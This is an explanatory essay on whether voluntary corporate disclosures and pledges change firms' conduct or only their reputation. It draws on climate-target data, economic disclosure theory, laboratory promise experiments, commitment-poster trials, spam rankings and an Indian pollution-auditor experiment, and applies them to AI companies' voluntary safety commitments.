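# Do voluntary public disclosures change what firms do, or only how they are seen?

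## What counts as voluntary disclosure, and how conduct is told apart from reputation

A voluntary disclosure is information that a firm publishes about its own conduct without being legally required to. Examples include a retailer's carbon report, a carmaker's promise to reach net-zero emissions, a software company's statement that it meets a security standard, and an artificial intelligence (AI) company's safety policy. Economists and accounting researchers have long studied whether these disclosures change what firms do or mainly improve how investors, customers and officials see them.

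The question matters most where a government accepts promises in place of rules, as the United States has done with AI under two presidents. The Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023 and built an executive order on them. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress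 was deadlocked over.

An accord like this improves safety somewhat with little effort if public promises change conduct. If they mostly change reputations, it could leave the public worse off, because firms can cite their voluntary efforts as proof that regulation is unnecessary. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for American electric utilities, made this argument in the 1990s, citing the emission goals that utilities had adopted under a voluntary programme.

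### Four forms of disclosure

The same firm often makes both voluntary and compulsory disclosures. A large American power plant must report its greenhouse gas emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, but its owner can choose whether to make a promise about emissions in 2040. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, quickly suspended it when opponents sued, and signalled in May 2026 that it would rescind it. Companies listed in the United States therefore have no standard duty to disclose their climate targets.

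The simplest form of voluntary disclosure is a report of a measured quantity. For example, a paper mill might report that it emitted 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, and anyone with an independent measurement could check that figure.

A target is a public promise to reach a stated result by a stated date. PepsiCo promised net-zero emissions by 2040, and in 2025 moved the date to 2050. This was a revision, a change to the text of a commitment, rather than a failure to meet it. Revisions are so common that anyone checking whether firms keep their targets has to track them separately. In Aldy and colleagues' database of targets from 2,986 US-listed companies, 83% of the companies with at least one emission target had changed a target before it fell due. About 42% of the revisions lowered the ambition and 15% raised it.

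In a self-attestation, a firm declares that it meets a standard, and no outsider checks the claim. For example, a software supplier might tick "yes" beside "we encrypt all stored data" on a customer's form. The alternative is third-party verification, in which an outsider with access to the underlying evidence checks the claim.

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated step if a stated condition arises. AI companies make many of these in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing for severe risks and on what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. A company might promise to add safeguards before releasing any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. Outsiders have trouble telling whether such a promise has been kept. If the company adds no safeguards, it may be because no model has reached the threshold or because nobody tested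 properly. The condition can also be loose enough to excuse almost anything. Constellation Energy, an American power company, has committed to carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". Unless it specifies how much support is enough, the company could miss the date and still maintain that it had kept its word.

### What makes a claim falsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if it is specific enough that an outsider could show it to be false with obtainable evidence. Many public statements are not. In December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that convenes policy discussions, published a set of AI principles that grew out of a meeting between King Charles and people from the AI industry. They include the need for AI to serve humans and for "prudence at the frontier" (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). It is hard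 to think of an event that would prove a company had broken them. The foundation presents them as a frame for judging choices and says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

The September accord was more concrete, but only somewhat. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company could hire nobody for two years and still plan to. It could choose a consultancy that depends on it for most of its income, let the consultancy look at one minor model, and keep the results secret. None of this would clearly breach the pledge as worded. A checkable version might read:

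> By 31 December 2026 we will sign a contract with an auditor that does no other business with us, and publish its name. By 30 June 2027 the auditor will have tested every model we sell to see whether it tries to enter outside computer systems without permission, and will publish its findings unedited.

A journalist could now catch a breach of the rewritten pledge by checking the date. The pledge meets the four conditions that Aldy and colleagues set for counting a corporate statement as a measurable emissions target: it is forward-looking, and it specifies a type of target, an amount (here, every model on sale) and a date. It also commits the company to publishing the evidence, which matters more for AI than for carbon because outsiders have few other ways to get it.

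The real accord has since moved partly in this direction. On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates for it. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January to review compliance, so a company that held no meeting could still claim to have kept that pledge.

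A precise claim can still be unfalsifiable. If a firm says "Every engineer logs in with a hardware key" but only employees can see the login records, an outsider cannot refute it. A falsifiable claim can also be easy to meet. A firm that has already signed the papers to close its coal plant can safely publish an exact target for the emissions that the closure will eliminate.

### Conduct and reputation

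Conduct is what a firm does, such as how much it emits, which security flaws it patches and which AI models it holds back from release. Reputation is how others regard the firm, which researchers track through ratings, the tone of press coverage and the share price. Scorecards, which publicly rate several firms against one set of criteria, mostly fall under reputation, although a firm may change its conduct to earn a better score.

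Sociologists use the term decoupling for cases where a firm publicly adopts a policy but its daily practice does not change. This can happen without bad faith, since a head office may sincerely adopt a policy that is not followed in its factories. Greenwashing is a less innocent form, in which a firm announces an environmental goal to improve its image without intending to do much to meet it.

Disclosure can affect both conduct and reputation, and a United Kingdom rule that took effect in 2013 seems to have done so. It required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found that the affected firms then cut emissions by about 8% relative to a control group of other European firms. *Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms*, which covers large companies listed in London, reports that the rule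 raised the market value of firms that had already been disclosing voluntarily and lowered the value of those that had not, even though the voluntary disclosers were the heavier emitters. Both findings concern a legal mandate and may not apply to voluntary disclosure, but they show why a study has to measure conduct and reputation separately.

Many studies measure only conduct or only reputation. Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), in *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, used emissions figures that large American companies had voluntarily disclosed for 2006 to 2008, and found that a firm's market value fell as its emissions rose. This is good evidence that investors paid attention to the figures, but market values cannot show whether publishing them led any firm to emit less.

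### Three obstacles

If firms with published climate targets cut emissions faster than firms without them, the reason may be that firms that already perform well, or already plan to improve, are more likely to disclose. This selection can occur at several stages. Much of the research on corporate climate targets relies on CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which sends companies a questionnaire. A firm decides whether to adopt a target, CDP decides whether to survey the firm, and the firm then decides whether to answer and whether to let CDP publish the answer. Aldy and colleagues instead built a database by searching companies' own publications. Of the more than 1,000 US-listed firms with a disclosed target in 2023, 58% appeared in that database but not in CDP's.

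In a raw comparison, selection can also make disclosure look less useful than it is, because dirty firms under pressure from regulators have their own reasons to publish something.

A second difficulty is that researchers often have only a firm's own account of its conduct, with no independent measurement. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry in which companies recorded their own emission reductions. Kim and Lyon, in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared those entries with actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. A researcher using only the registry would have wrongly concluded that participants had cut their emissions.

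Conduct is easy to tell apart from reputation in the case of carbon emissions, because power plants and factories leave independent records, but AI companies leave fewer such records. A decision not to release a dangerous model may never become public, and a rising count of patched security flaws could mean either more diligence or worse software.

Even with perfect measurements of well-matched firms, researchers still have to establish additionality, the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the disclosure or promise. A company's emissions may fall because it sold a subsidiary, the local electricity grid became cleaner, or a carbon tax or regulation forced the cut. If managers expected the fall and set a target to match it, the company will meet the target even though the target did not cause any of the reduction.

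### A worked example

In an invented industry, half the firms start publishing emissions reports and the other half never do. The table shows how much emissions fell in the three years before the first reports and the three years after.

| Period | Reporting firms | Other firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Three years after | 10% | 7% | 3 points |

The firms that published reports cut emissions by 10%, but the other firms cut theirs by 7% without publishing anything. Something else lowered emissions across the industry, perhaps cheaper clean electricity, so the reports don't explain the whole 10%.

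Difference-in-differences is the standard way to remove the effect of such common causes. It takes the change over time in an affected group and subtracts the change in an unaffected group, which estimates what would have happened anyway. Here the difference is 10 − 7 = 3 percentage points, which looks like a modest success for reporting.

The method assumes, however, that without the reports the two groups would have moved in parallel, and the earlier period gives good reason to doubt it. The reporting firms were already improving by 3 points more than the others before anyone had published a report. Subtracting that existing lead gives

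(10 − 7) − (5 − 2) = 0.

Both groups sped up by 5 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. The estimated effect of reporting is therefore zero, and the 3 points came from selection.

The estimate of zero assumes that the reporting firms' lead would have continued unchanged without the reports. If they had been running out of cheap improvements and their lead was about to shrink to 1 point, then the reports had an effect of 2 points. Perhaps the reporting firms had started cutting early because they knew they would soon have to show their figures, in which case part of the earlier lead was an effect of disclosure. Or the other firms may have cut emissions because their rivals' reports embarrassed them, in which case disclosure affected the comparison group too.

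Researchers can reduce these doubts. Downar and colleagues used difference-in-differences on a case where the law determined which firms had to report, which removes much of the selection problem. When disclosure is voluntary, firms choose whether to report, so the analysis has to model that choice. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* models which large American firms take part in CDP and uses difference-in-differences with a further comparison added. Total emissions increased at firms that had adopted carbon management practices but had not had outsiders audit their disclosures. However, basic disclosure was associated with an improvement in one measure of emissions intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business). A growing firm can emit more in total but less relative to its size, so the conclusion depends partly on which measure of conduct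 the researcher picks.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No method deals with all of these problems. Theory can identify the conditions under which a firm would gain by keeping a public promise, but not how often real firms face them. Experiments are strongest on additionality because the researcher randomly assigns who makes a promise or undergoes a check, which removes selection. However, the participants and stakes may be very different from those of a large company.

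Comparing reports with measured outcomes can expose false or selective reporting, and inspections can do the same for self-attested claims. Neither establishes that disclosure improved anything, because a company can report accurately without changing its behaviour. Scorecards show what companies have published and how one set of raters judged it, but they provide much weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies.

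Case histories follow a single company from the wording of a promise to the moment when keeping it became expensive. They are often the best way to learn why managers kept or dropped a commitment, but they reveal little about how often managers in general do so. Lawsuits can uncover internal documents that researchers can rarely get for themselves, because a court can order a firm to hand them over. New York State's case against ExxonMobil, for example, revealed how the company assessed carbon prices in different jurisdictions when it weighed investments, as Aldy and colleagues note. But plaintiffs sue the firms they already suspect, so selection affects this evidence too.

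## When theory says a public promise should change conduct

Economists have long argued that firms can be expected to disclose without being told to. If a firm can prove what it says, buyers will treat silence as bad news, so every firm except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling because the best firms leave the silent group first, followed by the next best.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated voluntary disclosure with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. Buyers can count them after the sale and hold the seller to the label, so the seller can be vague but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing seven.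 They should likewise presume that a box with no label is empty.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, goes through the steps using students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0:

1. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. Employers then assume that a silent student averages 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range.
2. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by revealing. The silent average drops to 2.45.
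3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs, and so on, until only a student with 2.0 has nothing to gain.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman facing a buyer of "extreme skepticism", who assumes that any withheld fact is unfavourable. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must be able to verify not only each separate fact but also the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

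In both models, the product's quality is already fixed when the seller decides what to say, so they show that disclosure can reveal conduct without showing that it can improve conduct. But a firm that expects buyers to learn its true quality and pay for it may raise that quality first, depending on what the improvement costs.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a fixed cost. In the grades example, suppose that revealing a transcript costs a student the equivalent of 0.2 grade points. Students below 2.4 then stay silent. The silent group averages 2.2, which is what a student with 2.4 would have left after disclosing. A higher cost silences more students, as Richardson (2001) notes in a summary of Verrecchia's result in *Discretionary Disclosure*. For a firm, the cost might be an auditor's fee or the value of the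 information to competitors. An AI company that published detailed safety test results, for example, might also reveal to its rivals how capable its next model is.

Unravelling also stops if some firms have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. One answer, which Smith sets out, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. If one student in five has no transcript to show, and these students average 3.0 like everybody else, students with transcripts stay silent when their grades are below about 2.62. If half have no transcript, the cut-off rises to about 2.83.

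Silence therefore counts against a firm only when outsiders know the firm has the information. A power company obviously knows how much coal it burned. An AI company that publishes no results on whether its model can help build a weapon may have bad results, or it may never have run the test.

Buyers also have to know what to ask. Grossman accepted that a law requiring disclosure might help when they don't, as with a house that could have any of a thousand defects. And people may fail to draw the sceptical inference, a possibility researchers have tested in the laboratory.

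### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A promise is harder to verify than a report because when a firm announces a target for 2040, there are no results yet to check. Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify "cheap talk". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two main branches of the theory, and studies the cases between them, where lying is possible but penalized.

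Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can convey information, but only in coarse categories, and that it conveys more when the two sides want similar things. Suppose a company knows how risky its product is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. An official wants to set the level of oversight equal to the risk, and the company wants it 10 points lower. If the official believed exact figures, a company with a risk of 70 would report 60, so the official can't trust exact figures.

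A choice between "low" and "high" can still work. Suppose companies with risks under 70 say "low" and the rest say "high". The official responds with the middle of each range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A company at exactly 70 wants oversight of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by switching. Safer companies prefer 35 and riskier ones prefer 85, so all of them answer truthfully. But if companies wanted oversight 25 or more points below their risk, the official would learn nothing even from this choice. The same is true if companies want the lightest possible oversight whatever their risk.

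Grossman described how a seller who cannot prove quality in advance can make a promise more credible by offering to pay if the product fails. A lawyer who cannot convey the merits of a whole career can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A company could do something similar with a climate target by naming a sum it would pay for missing it. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often.

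### Half-truths and the threat of an audit

Firms can also mislead people with true statements. The cruise company Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress when it had installed the equipment on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where state law was strict. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) use the case in *Greenwash* to define greenwash as publishing good news about a firm's record while holding back the bad, which is narrower than what most people mean by the word.

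In one model, a firm has two activities, each of which turns out to be an environmental success or failure. The manager may or may not learn each result before reporting, and can withhold results but cannot falsify them. A manager who knows of one success and one failure can raise the share price by reporting only the success, but an activist may audit the firm and punish it for the omission.

If there is no penalty, every manager in this position discloses the success and hides the failure. If the expected penalty is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure, no manager does this. Firms that outsiders expected to do badly disclose both results, since the success is a pleasant surprise and investors learn little from the failure. Firms that outsiders expected to do well disclose neither, because investors already assume success and disclosing the failure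 would hurt the firm.

Firms stop disclosing when their chance of success exceeds 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the manager knows any given result. This threshold is 67% when θ is 0.5 and 91% when θ is 0.9. Scrutiny therefore produces more disclosure when outsiders are confident that managers know their own record.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, managers have a reason not to find out their firm's environmental impact. A firm gains nothing by installing a system to track it, and having one makes the firm's silence look worse. Lyon and Maxwell leave out other benefits of such systems, such as help in complying with regulations, so real firms have more reason to install them than the model implies. They also leave out any decision to pollute less. Successes and failures occur by chance in the model, so it predicts how audits change what firms report, but not how much they emit.

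### Promises that hold off regulation

The threat of a new law can make firms change what they do as well as what they say. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that consumers have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pollution law would be worth 15 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 10. They will campaign, for a net gain of 5. If the industry first makes voluntary cuts worth 6 to them, the law would add only 9, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they won't campaign. The consumers end up with 6 instead of 5, and the industry avoids the stricter law.

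However, the industry has no reason to go much beyond 6, and no reason to act at all unless the threat is credible. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat by growth in conservation group membership, and found that releases of toxic chemicals fell more where membership had grown. This evidence is only suggestive, because growing membership might also reflect other local changes that discourage pollution.

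An industry may also avoid stricter regulation while offering very little. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

### Why a sincere promise may change nothing

The economic models treat a firm as one decision-maker, which poorly describes a company with 50,000 employees. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan traced decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, to a conflict between what society expects of an organisation and what its daily work requires.

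In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2014) connect this idea with the research on disclosure. They argue that growing firms feel the conflict between outside expectations and internal efficiency most sharply, because they need permits and goodwill to expand. Decoupling can be temporary, with practice catching up to policy some years later. Some firms also understate their achievements, which Kim and Lyon call brownwash. A company with low profits may not want its shareholders to know how much it has spent on cutting emissions.

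### A model with five quantities

A small model brings several of these ideas together. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A firm decides whether to take some costly step, such as fitting filters to its chimneys, and whether to promise publicly that it will. The five quantities are:

- *a*, the gain from announcing, such as better press or a lighter touch from regulators
- *b*, the firm's own benefit from acting, such as lower fuel bills
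- *c*, the cost of acting
- *p*, the chance that somebody notices a broken promise
- *L*, the loss to the firm if somebody does

The firm has four options.

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Say nothing and do nothing | 0 |
| Act without announcing | b − c |
| Announce and keep the promise | a + b − c |
| Announce and break the promise | a − pL |

As long as *a* is positive, announcing and keeping the promise beats acting quietly. It beats doing nothing if *c* is less than *a* + *b*. It beats breaking the promise if *a* + *b* − *c* is greater than *a* − *pL*, which simplifies to *c* being less than *b* + *pL*. The firm therefore makes and keeps the promise when *c* is less than *b* plus the smaller of *a* and *pL*.

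Some of these firms would have acted anyway, namely those for which *c* is less than *b*. The promise therefore changes conduct only when

b < c < b + min(a, pL).

Let *a* = 5, *b* = 2 and *L* = 20. If outsiders notice one breach in ten, *pL* is 2 and the promise changes conduct for costs between 2 and 4. If they notice half of all breaches, *pL* is 10. Because *a* is now smaller than *pL*, it sets the upper limit, and the range runs from 2 to 7.

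Now take a firm with a cost of 10. Keeping the promise would give it 5 + 2 − 10 = −3, whatever the value of p. When p = 0.1, breaking the promise is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the firm promises and does nothing. When p = 0.5, breaking it is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the firm makes no promise. It doesn't act in either case, so better checking removes a false promise without changing the firm's conduct.

The next table applies the same numbers to twelve firms with costs of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 11.5.

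| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that promise | 12 | 7 |
| Promises kept | 4 | 7 |
| Kept, but the firm would have acted anyway | 2 | 2 |
| Kept because of the promise | 2 | 5 |
| Promises broken | 8 | 0 |
| Firms that stay silent | 0 | 5 |

The number of promises fell from 12 to 7, which misleadingly suggests that things got worse. The number of kept promises is a more accurate measure, but it still overstates the promises' effect because it includes two improvements that would have happened anyway.

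Checking also stops changing conduct beyond a certain point. Once *p* reaches 0.25, *pL* equals *a*, and catching more breaches changes no firm's conduct. More firms would then act only if the reward for promising rose or the cost of acting fell. Raising *L* has the same effect as raising *p*, so heavier legal liability could lead some firms to delete their claims instead of living up to them.

The model's weakest assumption is that *a* is fixed. When p = 0.1, all twelve firms promise and eight break their word. An audience that understood this would give them less credit, as the theory of cheap talk suggests, and *a* would shrink. Silence might also hurt a firm once its rivals have all made promises. For firms that fear their shareholders' reaction, *a* could be negative, and they would act quietly or not at all. Decoupling raises a different problem. The head office may receive *a* while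 a factory manager has to bear *c*, and a penalty that never reaches that manager won't get the filters fitted.

Firms often learn the true cost only after they have promised. By then they have already received *a*, so they compare b − c with −pL. When p = 0.5, a firm that expected a cost of 3 and discovers that it is 10 will still keep its promise, because it loses 8 by acting and 10 by breaking the promise. But if it can rewrite the promise and lose only 3 in reputation, it will do that instead. It will then keep the original promise only if the cost of acting is no more than 5.

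### Predictions to test

If these theories are roughly right, promises that nobody checks should have little effect on conduct. Firms that make them may still perform better than other firms, but mostly because of selection. If unchecked promises do change behaviour considerably, the theories are missing something, perhaps that some managers dislike breaking their word.

When checks become more likely or penalties heavier, fewer firms should make promises, and a larger share of those that do should keep them. Broken and rewritten promises should be most common where keeping them cost much more than firms expected. When firms choose what to report, outsiders who measure the whole firm should find a worse record than the one it published. Firms that act voluntarily to prevent a law should do less once the law no longer looks likely.

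Silent firms are difficult to study because they usually leave no record of deciding against a promise. A dataset of published promises would miss the five silent firms in the table. To find them, researchers have to follow the same group of firms from before the scrutiny increased.

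## Experiments on promises, disclosure and independent checks

The unravelling argument works only if people treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose information that a receiver wanted, and the receiver then acted on the disclosure or on the silence. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct.

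In the example of students with grade averages between 2.0 and 4.0, unravelling stops early if employers assume that every silent student averages 2.6. Students below 2.6 then do best by saying nothing. Their true average is 2.3, so employers overrate them by 0.3 points on average, and the weakest students gain the most.

Receivers made this mistake when they had no repeated feedback. An employer who kept hiring silent students would probably learn from the results, and so might investors who follow hundreds of firms. But someone judging an AI company that has published no results from a safety test may never find out what the test would have shown.

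### Promises that nobody can enforce

If people cared only about money, a promise that nobody could check would not change what they did. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. The trusted player can keep $14 and leave the first player with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays the first player $12 five times in six. A first player who gets nothing cannot tell whether the other kept the $14 or rolled and lost. When trusted players could send a message beforehand, many promised to roll, and trusted players rolled more often than in games without messages.

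Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt aversion, a dislike of falling short of what other people expect. A promise would then work by raising the other person's expectations. The rival explanation is that people prefer to keep their word regardless of what others expect. The difference matters for corporate pledges because a pledge that nobody believed would create no expectations to disappoint, but it could still influence a manager who dislikes breaking promises.

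The 2006 game could not separate the two explanations, because a promise and the expectations it created always occurred together. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated them in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs exchanged short messages, and a computer then picked one member of each pair to choose between the same two options, now in euros. In half the pairs, it also gave the chooser a new partner. Choosers knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages, but the partners did not know they had been switched. Partners who had received a promise therefore expected as much whether or not they were still paired with the person who had made it.

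| Choosers who had promised to roll | Share who rolled |
|---|---|
| Still with the partner they had promised | 73% |
| With a new partner who had a promise from someone else | 54% |
| With a new partner who had no promise | 52% |

Choosers believed that partners in the first two rows had similar expectations (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1), so expectations cannot explain the gap of 19 percentage points. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping promises for its own sake.

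The design also deals with selection. People who make promises may be more generous to begin with, which complicates any comparison with choosers who kept their original partners and had made no promise, 52% of whom rolled. The table includes only choosers who had promised, and the computer switched partners at random. This comparison also gives a rough measure of additionality. Promise-makers rolled 73% of the time for their own partners and 54% of the time for strangers to whom they had promised nothing, so most of those who kept their promises would probably have rolled anyway.

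Guilt still seems to play some part. When experimenters varied what promise-makers thought the other side expected, this also changed how the promise-makers behaved. Concern for reputation looks less important, at least in the laboratory. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the 2006 game under a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out the influence of an outside observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

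The wording of a promise matters, however. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), a follow-up, let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing. Players then behaved much as they did when they could send no messages. A company that signs a pledge drafted by somebody else is arguably closer to this version of the game than to the original.

In Vanberg's experiment, choosers were no more likely to roll for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else than for one who had received none. In a large firm, the executive who signs a climate pledge usually leaves plant managers to carry it out, and may have retired before it falls due. The comparison is imperfect because the students had no shared employer, whereas a chief executive can give staff orders. But it suggests that people's dislike of breaking their own promises is not enough to make an organisation keep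 its commitments.

### Doctors who signed a poster

In *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (2014), Meeker, Knight and colleagues tested a public commitment by professionals. They recruited 14 clinicians at five Los Angeles clinics and randomly chose seven to display a poster in their examination rooms for 12 weeks. The poster had the clinician's photograph and signature and a promise to avoid antibiotics likely to do more harm than good. The researchers counted antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that the drugs do not help, such as colds and acute bronchitis.

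| | Before | During the 12 weeks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with posters | 43.5% | 33.7% | −9.8 |
| Clinicians without posters | 42.8% | 52.7% | +9.9 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 19.7 percentage points. The clinicians did not seem to be relabelling illnesses to justify the drugs, which would have been an easy way to look better without prescribing any differently.

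Half of the estimated effect comes from the rise in the comparison group. The posters went up during the cold and flu season, so without them prescribing may well have risen in both groups. But the 12 weeks included only 235 patient visits, and with seven clinicians on each side, one unusual doctor could shift the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 33 percentage points.

The posters may also have changed what patients asked for. Meeker and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has just read why antibiotics don't cure colds may be less likely to request them. If so, the trial is partly evidence about the effect of educating customers, and less about the effect of a promise.

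The result did not replicate in Britain. Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020), in *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*, ran a larger type of trial that randomised whole groups instead of individual doctors. Commitment posters had no effect on prescribing in the United Kingdom, according to *French general practitioners’ and patients’ acceptability of a public commitment charter*, which reports interviews about a similar scheme in France. Few of the French doctors interviewed felt the charter publicly committed them to anything. It hung in the waiting room, where patients did not always read it and doctors could forget it.

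The Los Angeles posters displayed a named person's promise in the room where that person made the decision, and the patient affected could see it. A pledge on a company's sustainability page has none of these features and looks more like the French charter.

Other kinds of social pressure have also changed prescribing. In a later trial led by Meeker, requiring clinicians to justify their prescriptions cut prescribing rates by 7.0% relative to a control group, and comparing clinicians with their peers cut them by 5.2%, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. Suggesting alternative treatments had no significant effect.

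### Ranking firms by the spam they send

Researchers have tried peer comparison on companies too, using the volume of spam that leaves their networks. Heavy spam often means that intruders control some of a company's computers, and outsiders can measure it without the company's help. A study in eight countries estimated that publishing such figures on the website SpamRankings.net reduced spam by about 16%, though the study did not fully randomise who was exposed.

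He, Lee and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in a randomised field experiment, reported in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* According to the McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Andrew Whinston, one of the four researchers, later argued that the federal government should set up a body to track companies' security on several indicators and name the worst offenders.

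Another randomised experiment covered 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. The researchers used email and websites to tell half of them how vulnerable they appeared and how they ranked against their peers. These firms' security improved relative to the control group, and the fall in spam was statistically significant on one measure.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for corporate disclosure, because the subjects were firms and the researchers measured conduct independently. But an email about a security problem also alerts the firm's technicians, who might fix it even if nobody else could see the ranking. Cleaning up infected computers is also cheap compared with replacing a power station or delaying an AI model, and the firms had not chosen to publish anything themselves.

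### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers with a conflict of interest, such as a financial reason to make clients overestimate something's value. Disclosing the conflict could make the advice more biased, and clients who learned of the conflict generally did not discount the advice enough.

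In a hypothetical example, an object is worth $10 and the adviser earns more if the client guesses high. Without disclosure, the adviser says $12 and the client believes it. With disclosure, the adviser says $16 and the client, now wary, takes off $3. The client therefore guesses $13, which is further from the true value than $12. Disclosure makes the client's guess less accurate whenever it increases the adviser's exaggeration by more than it increases the client's discount.

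Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more. One is strategic, because advisers expect clients to discount the advice and so start higher. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers who have given fair warning feel entitled to mislead. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both in further experiments.

Other laboratory studies have found that feedback, sanctions and social norms soften these effects. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect, who informed clients about the value of jars of coins. They argue that compulsory disclosure can make conflicts worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments because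 they think these often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. They argue that a conflict remains dangerous after disclosure in medicine and similar settings.

These experiments tested the disclosure of a motive, whereas a carbon report discloses conduct, so they do not show that carbon reports make firms pollute more. They are more relevant to auditors, who still have a reason to please the client after disclosing that the client pays them.

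### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers changed the conflict of interest facing pollution auditors. The state requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to its pollution control board, and under the usual system each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the readings.

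Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
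- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year they tied auditors' pay to accuracy, so the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

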